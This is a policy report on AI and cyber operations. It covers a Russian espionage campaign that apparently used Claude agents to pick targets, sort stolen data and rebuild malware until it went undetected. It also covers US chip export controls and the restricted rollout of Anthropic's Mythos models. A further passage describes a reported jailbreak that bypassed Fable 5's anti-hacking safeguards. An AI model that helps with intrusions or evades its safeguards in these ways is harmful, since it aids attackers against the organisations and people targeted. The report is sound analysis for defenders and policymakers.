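The Russian operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closest to GTG-1002. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national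 identity records.

The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing whom to phish to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on new detection rules to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools. If agents can replace those tools within hours, each rule delays attackers much less, though Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory".

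People still chose each target in this campaign. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. Automation mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that spies and criminals would once have ignored.

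## Chip export controls: what computing power buys in cyber operations

Every automated hacking attempt needs computing power, and American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, which are made largely in Taiwan. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners, to keep the best chips and the machines that make them out of China. American officials list hacking among the reasons for the controls. But hacking needs far less computing power than training a model, so it is one of the harder uses to restrict by controlling chips.

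### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules in October 2022, requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips or certain chipmaking equipment to China. It cited concerns about weapons design, military modernisation and mass surveillance. In October 2023 BIS tightened the technical limits and extended the rules to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

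BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip rated 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls, as do some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

In January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The existing strict controls remained in place for Macau and for China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country, including India, Israel and some EU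 members such as Poland, got a national quota for 2025 to 2027. Buyers there could also place small orders without a licence, and data centre operators that met security standards could get far more.

The Diffusion Rule also created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that a thief can instantly copy stolen weights anywhere in the world, whereas chips have to be shipped. The rule exempted open-weight models and placed no new restriction on using a closed model through its developer's service. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI could support "powerful offensive cyber operations", but the rule did not cover foreign hackers with ordinary accounts, like the operators of GTG-1002.

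The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though many accounts call the May 2025 announcement the rescission. In the eighteen months between, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. By the time BIS removed 4E091, the government was already controlling models through letters to individual developers.

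### The H200 sales that mostly did not happen

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, could sell its H200 to China. The H200 is from Nvidia's older Hopper generation but is much faster than anything the controls had allowed. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the level at which the strictest controls begin, and also limits their memory bandwidth. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

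China then held up the trade. By May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

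Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. But Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters story that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to let them in. If both figures are right, most of the chips in Hong Kong must be unsold or have come through some other channel.

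Nvidia announced the halt a week after Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, stepped down as chief executive. Huang was back by early December, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, do not expect the old policy to return with him. There still seems to be a legal route for selling H200s to China, but Nvidia is not using it, and Beijing had been rejecting most of the chips.

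### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have two other ways to get American computing power: smuggle the chips in, or rent time on chips that stay abroad.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI says the evidence comes mostly from indictments and press reports, which rarely cover smugglers who were never caught.

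Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, regards the gap as a sign of smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, though rarely by a factor of six. Nanos and colleagues, using their own data, put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 in a data centre draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so that total would be equivalent to roughly a million H100s, which is within Epoch's range.

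Renting chips was simpler because it was generally legal. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted there, says the training may have taken place in foreign data centres.

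The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress in early December 2026, would amend the main export control law to let BIS regulate remote access directly. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not wait for the bill. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. By controlling shipments according to who will use the chips, BIS may hope to manage without the bill. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about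 the legality of past arrangements contestable. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

"Significant" means a combined rating above 12 million at one data centre or at several linked ones. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many hacking agents. A customer could apparently also exceed the threshold in total by using several unconnected data centres that each stay below it.

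The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diversion. American-owned operators there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Local companies now need Washington's permission to buy the best American chips for running open-weight models, even though running these models on domestic hardware was supposed to make their countries less reliant on Washington.

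### How much compute each side has

Epoch publishes two kinds of estimate, and they give different answers because they measure different things.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI compute each company owns. Epoch estimates how many chips the main designers have sold, then uses financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and its own data on large data centres to divide them among the buyers. By its estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Five American companies together owned more than 70%, and Google alone had about 25%, or around 5 million H100-equivalents.

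The second estimate, of where chips end up, relies mainly on customs records. These work well because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are slower models.

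The two Chinese figures are closer than they look. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, Chinese companies' 5% is about a million. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling raises China's share to about 8%, and using its highest estimate raises it to about 12%. Neither figure includes the foreign data centres, so the compute available to Chinese developers is larger by an unknown amount.

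China also publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used an older Epoch dataset of large computing clusters, warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. It is hard to doubt that the United States has several times as much computing power as China, but whether it has five times as much or ten is much less certain.

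### What compute buys a hacker

States can use compute in cyber competition to train a capable model, run many copies of it against many targets, or have it search one piece of software for flaws for a very long time. Chip controls do not affect these uses equally.

Chip export controls hinder training most. Training takes many thousands of fast chips working together for weeks or months, ideally in one place with very fast connections between them. That many chips are difficult to smuggle or hide. A state that cannot train at this scale is at a disadvantage in every later operation, because a weaker model needs far more inference to do equally well, if it can do so at all.

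Running agents is much harder to prevent. Agents attacking different targets do not need to communicate, so an intelligence service can spread them across old, Chinese or smuggled chips and small rented clusters. At the NCSC's figure of about £65 an attempt, a thousand attempts would cost about £65,000, a trivial sum for a government.

Chip ratings are also a poor guide to how many agents a data centre can run, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory probably hold back Chinese inference more than the limits on processing speed do. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit under an earlier limit. The chip calculated slowly but had fast memory,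 so it was quite good at inference. The United States tightened its controls on the H20 in 2025.

Long searches for flaws fall between the two. They don't need a huge cluster, but they can use an almost unlimited number of tokens, with diminishing returns. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a fivefold increase in the token budget let the models solve another 8% of the tasks, so each doubling added about 3.5 percentage points.

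The United States has about seven times China's compute. If both countries had the same model and put the same share of their compute into the same set of tasks, the American advantage would be just under three doublings of compute, which would add about ten percentage points, a useful but not decisive gain. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a single set of tests, and some tasks, such as The Last Ones, seem to require a minimum compute budget.

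Compute is more useful when a state spreads it across many programs or networks. Seven times as many agents can examine roughly seven times as many programs or attack seven times as many networks. This could matter more for defence, since defenders have more software to check than attackers do. A compute lead may therefore do more to help the United States fix its own software than to stop China from attacking it, provided that American companies and agencies use the compute to find and fix flaws.

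### How falling prices wear the controls down

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on general benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applies to hacking, the NCSC's attempt, which cost £65 in early 2026, would cost about £5 in early 2027 and about 40p in early 2028.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how long a compute lead lasts. Suppose one country has enough compute for a certain number of attacks today and its rival has a seventh as much. At a 13-fold annual decline, the rival can carry out the same number of equally good attacks about nine months later.

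The cost of hacking may fall more slowly than the general rate. Many of the benchmarks behind such estimates use fairly short questions, which small, cheap models soon learn to answer. An intrusion is a long chain of steps in which one mistake can end the attempt, so cheap models may take longer to become capable of it. If the cost fell only threefold a year, the £65 attempt would cost about £22 after one year, and the rival would need almost two years to catch up instead of nine months.

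The rival also needs to get the cheaper model, by building it, downloading it or opening an account under a false name. Even then, it gets an old level of performance for less money. The £65 attack got a little over halfway through an undefended network. By the time that attack costs £5, the leading country will have much better models and some targets will have improved their defences.

Chip controls delay access to any given level of hacking ability, probably by months or a couple of years. This helps if defenders use the time to patch their systems, but it does very little for a water utility that will still have the same default password in two years.

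### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up China's replacement of American chips?

Supporters of the controls can point to how few chips China makes. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The think tank IFP says American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale.

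Huang has long argued the opposite, and in April 2026 he said that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States. Critics of the controls add that a Chinese company without access to Nvidia chips has to buy Chinese ones, so its money and engineers' time go into improving them.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China by rated performance, though Epoch AI cautions that this may not match performance in practice. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen from more than 20% before the tighter controls to about 5% by spring 2026, according to *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, an article on the website Blockport. The article also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to use Huawei chips for both training and inference, and that Alibaba has begun mass-producing its own AI chips.

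The H200 episode partly tested the argument that access to Nvidia chips discourages China from building its own. When Washington relaxed the rule, Beijing turned most of the chips away, apparently because its planners worried about that effect. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware. IFP had predicted something similar, that China would guarantee customers for its chipmakers no matter what the United States sold.

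This weakens the case for selling, because the sales would not have stopped the substitution, but it does not show that the controls were harmless. By the time of the H200 offer, China had spent three years learning that Washington could cut off its supply, and without that experience it might have been more willing to keep buying. Nobody can say how large Huawei's chip business would be today without the controls.

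Both sides may be right about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese chipmakers customers, while restrictions on equipment and memory stop them from making enough chips to meet the demand. The combination has worked so far, in that China has switched suppliers without closing the gap in compute. It would work much less well if China learned to make the equipment and memory itself, because the controls on finished chips would then have given its industry a protected home market.

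For hacking, though, a small part of China's compute is enough. Epoch's median estimate puts the smuggled chips alone at hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and one-thousandth of those would run many agents. A security ministry can presumably get that much from domestic companies whatever happens to the rest of the industry. The controls have more effect on the quality of the model those agents run on, which depends on Chinese developers' training compute and on how much they can learn from American models.

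The November rule may give Chinese chipmakers an opening abroad as well. Data centres in south-east Asia must now prove they do not serve Chinese customers above the threshold, get a licence, or buy from someone other than Nvidia. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Huawei can replace very little of that for now, because it cannot make enough chips even for China.

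## Claude Mythos Preview: which governments got access

Even without an export rule, a developer can keep a finished model from other countries by not selling it. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans for a general release. About 50 organisations, most of them American, received access to the model to look for flaws in important software. Over the next two months, foreign governments, banks and some American agencies also tried to get access.

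### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

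Anthropic expected other developers to build models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview before long, and it had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from using its own model for attacks. It therefore wanted the makers of important software to fix as many flaws as they could first. Project Glasswing began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

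By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and high or critical. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for its partners' 10,000 flaws, so the true number of serious flaws among them may be smaller.

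By then, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a total of 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, apparently of every severity. It was early to judge the pace of fixes, since software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already asking Anthropic to slow down.

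### How large the jump was

AISI tested the model in April. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. It also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

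*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the true lead could be anywhere from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some had called its equal, was about three months ahead of the trend. Some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

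The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also funded a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code.

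The toughest test was curl, a heavily checked data transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model's advantage in this kind of work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter, which saves reviewers time. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access can't isolate the model's effect either, because the firms with access also got money to run it.

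A country without Mythos Preview therefore lacked a real advantage, but it could probably still find many of the flaws in its own systems with models that anyone could buy.

### April: American agencies and one British institute

On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the risks, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they encouraged the banks to test their own systems with the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as a partner.

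In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. While the two sides fought in court, the White House negotiated over letting agencies use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, while another accused the company of "fear tactics".

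By 21 April the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly examining the model and the NSA was using it, but CISA had received only a briefing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The gap was odd because power companies and banks look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first. The agency had also lost more than a third of its staff. It got full access only in June, and the White House still had not told it clearly how to use the model (Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026)).

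Outside the United States, only Britain had the model in April, through AISI. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times, but they could not agree on how to share it. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, met Anthropic staff in San Francisco and gained "meaningful insight" but not access. These details come from the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprint of a New York Times report. India was negotiating with Anthropic and the American government, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

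The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". On 22 April an industry group that the Bank convenes discussed the model and declared the financial sector "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)), although the big British banks could not try the model on their own systems.

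### What the White House decided

Anthropic decided by itself to withhold the model and appears to have chosen the first partners the same way. The White House became involved in late April, when the company wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that an administration official confirmed that the White House opposed the expansion. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the opposition to security concerns and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without disrupting the government's own use.

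That second worry looks self-interested, and the timing supports this. On 29 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's label.

These accounts describe opposition rather than a legal order, but Anthropic did not announce an expansion for another month. Meanwhile, foreign governments began to hear from Washington about access. On 12 May, Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would get access to the model within two weeks (Jiji Press, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). A source quoted in *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) said the companies included the country's three largest banks.

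British banks still lacked access to the model in late May. On 29 May Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to let them try it but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another, according to Milliken (2026), in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. The administration may not have had much of a process, as a week earlier Trump had postponed signing an executive order that was expected to set up a voluntary way for developers to consult the government before releasing advanced models.

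From late April, then, the White House seems to have had an informal veto over new members. Who approved which organisation is not public.

### June: 150 more organisations

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the American government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

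Anthropic refused to name the countries that got access, according to IDM, an Australian trade publication. Capital Brief repeats a list that the Financial Times got from one unnamed person. The 15 countries on it are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea, Japan, India, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The Financial Times also named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and several companies, including Samsung.

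Officials confirmed only some of this:

- **Canada:** The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 2 June that the government had access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026)). In April, before Canada had it, he had called Anthropic's caution "the responsible path".
- **Japan:** Katayama said on the same day that the government and several financial institutions were among the new members (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)). That was three weeks after Bessent promised access within two.
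- **Australia:** The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of the government and private companies, according to Information Age. Anthropic had already briefed the central bank, the Treasury and 170 representatives of important infrastructure (Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*).
- **India:** Unnamed sources said that fewer than ten organisations had access, some of them government agencies (Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

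Organisations on the list could not always use the model. Anthropic told the European Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). They then had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic, an American company, could see of EU systems when European officials ran the model on them (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). ENISA's testing became public only in September. By then it was using the successor, Mythos 5, but did not have access to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

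A country can also be listed as having access when few of its banks do, as in Britain. AISI had the model from the start, and the Financial Times counted Britain among the June entrants. Yet in mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. By then the American government had also suspended and then partly restored access to Mythos 5.

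### OpenAI's wider offer

In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It was not as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but OpenAI offered it to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

OpenAI also approached governments that were still waiting for access from Anthropic. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a new model and began contacting member states. The previous week, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). In Japan, some large financial institutions had permission to use GPT-5.5 by 29 May, a few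 days before Anthropic gave any of them access, Katayama said at a press conference (Financial Services Agency, 2026).

Epoch AI's findings offer some support for both companies' approaches. Many defenders can search for flaws at the same time, and older models were already good at it, so thousands of people with a slightly weaker model may well find more flaws than 50 organisations using the best one. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at exploiting flaws, the skill attackers would most want. It therefore makes sense to restrict the model that is best at exploiting flaws while giving many more people one that is good enough to find them.

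Each new user also adds an account that someone could steal or misuse, which is a reason to keep the list short. But Lowenkron and Anderson report that a few people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, even though the list was short.

In October 2026 Anthropic adopted an approach closer to OpenAI's. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

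### The case for and against a short list

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that many of the fixes help everyone. When Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw, users in Argentina get the update whether or not their country is on an access list. This weakens the claim that Anthropic left unlisted countries defenceless, but doesn't fully answer it, because Microsoft can't fix a bank's own software or a ministry's 20-year-old database. Someone with a good model has to examine those separately, which is largely why British banks wanted Mythos Preview.

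The head start was also short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, a developer on trend would catch up in November, and one as far ahead of trend as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5 would catch up in about August. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. That is enough time for Apple to fix its software, but it leaves much less room for a power company that had to wait until June for access and then had to start looking for flaws.

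Bailey objected that banks are too interconnected for any country to protect only its own. This seems right, and it applies to the United States too, since an American bank that has fixed all its own flaws still has to deal with foreign banks that have not.

Australia's United States Studies Centre argues that no weaker model would be enough to patch the flaws if Mythos's abilities spread. Epoch's evidence suggests this claim is too strong, at least for finding flaws. By July, India's technology ministry was testing critical code with other frontier models while still asking for access to Mythos 5, according to Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

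The complaint that a company was making foreign policy was fair in April. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told The New York Times that a company could restrict access "using criteria that are opaque and unappealable". In June Anthropic gave a rough criterion. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But this criterion favours large countries and global software companies. The only electricity company in a country of five million people could be vital to everyone there and still fall far short of that number. None of the countries that the Financial Times named is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia.

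Once the White House was involved, the American government also had a say in who could join. Governments usually make such decisions in foreign policy, but like the company, this one published no criteria. A state that depended on them for access had to persuade both and could not appeal either's decision.

The EU's AI Act offered some hope of legal leverage, because it lets the Commission demand access to models from 2 August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). But in April the law firm CMS doubted that the Act clearly covered a model that its developer had not put on the European market (*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). If the Act did not cover such a model, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos also kept it from the regulator with the strongest powers to inspect it.

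The delays may also hurt the United States. Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry appointed to advise on AI in banking, said in July that Britain should build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies outside the United States, such as those in France and China.

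## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the spring of 2026, the White House influenced who could use Anthropic's best models without issuing a formal order. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a formal order, and within hours Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether the department had the power to issue it.

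### What happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. According to a person close to the White House cited in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then told the government about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

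On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

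Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

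On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

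Some accounts give different dates. Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, which may be when users regained access rather than when Lutnick approved the return.

Glasswing members abroad did not regain access to Mythos 5 as soon as the order ended. On 30 June only a set of American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the others. The US government therefore kept informal influence over who could use the model after the order ended.

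### How serious was the bypass?

Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, likened the result to a working cyber weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said officials had described their evidence only verbally.

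Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had seen turned up a few simple, already known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But its tests had by then shown that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

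Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, may also have been less alarmed than the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked in July whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had done its own analysis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, so this agreement isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon.

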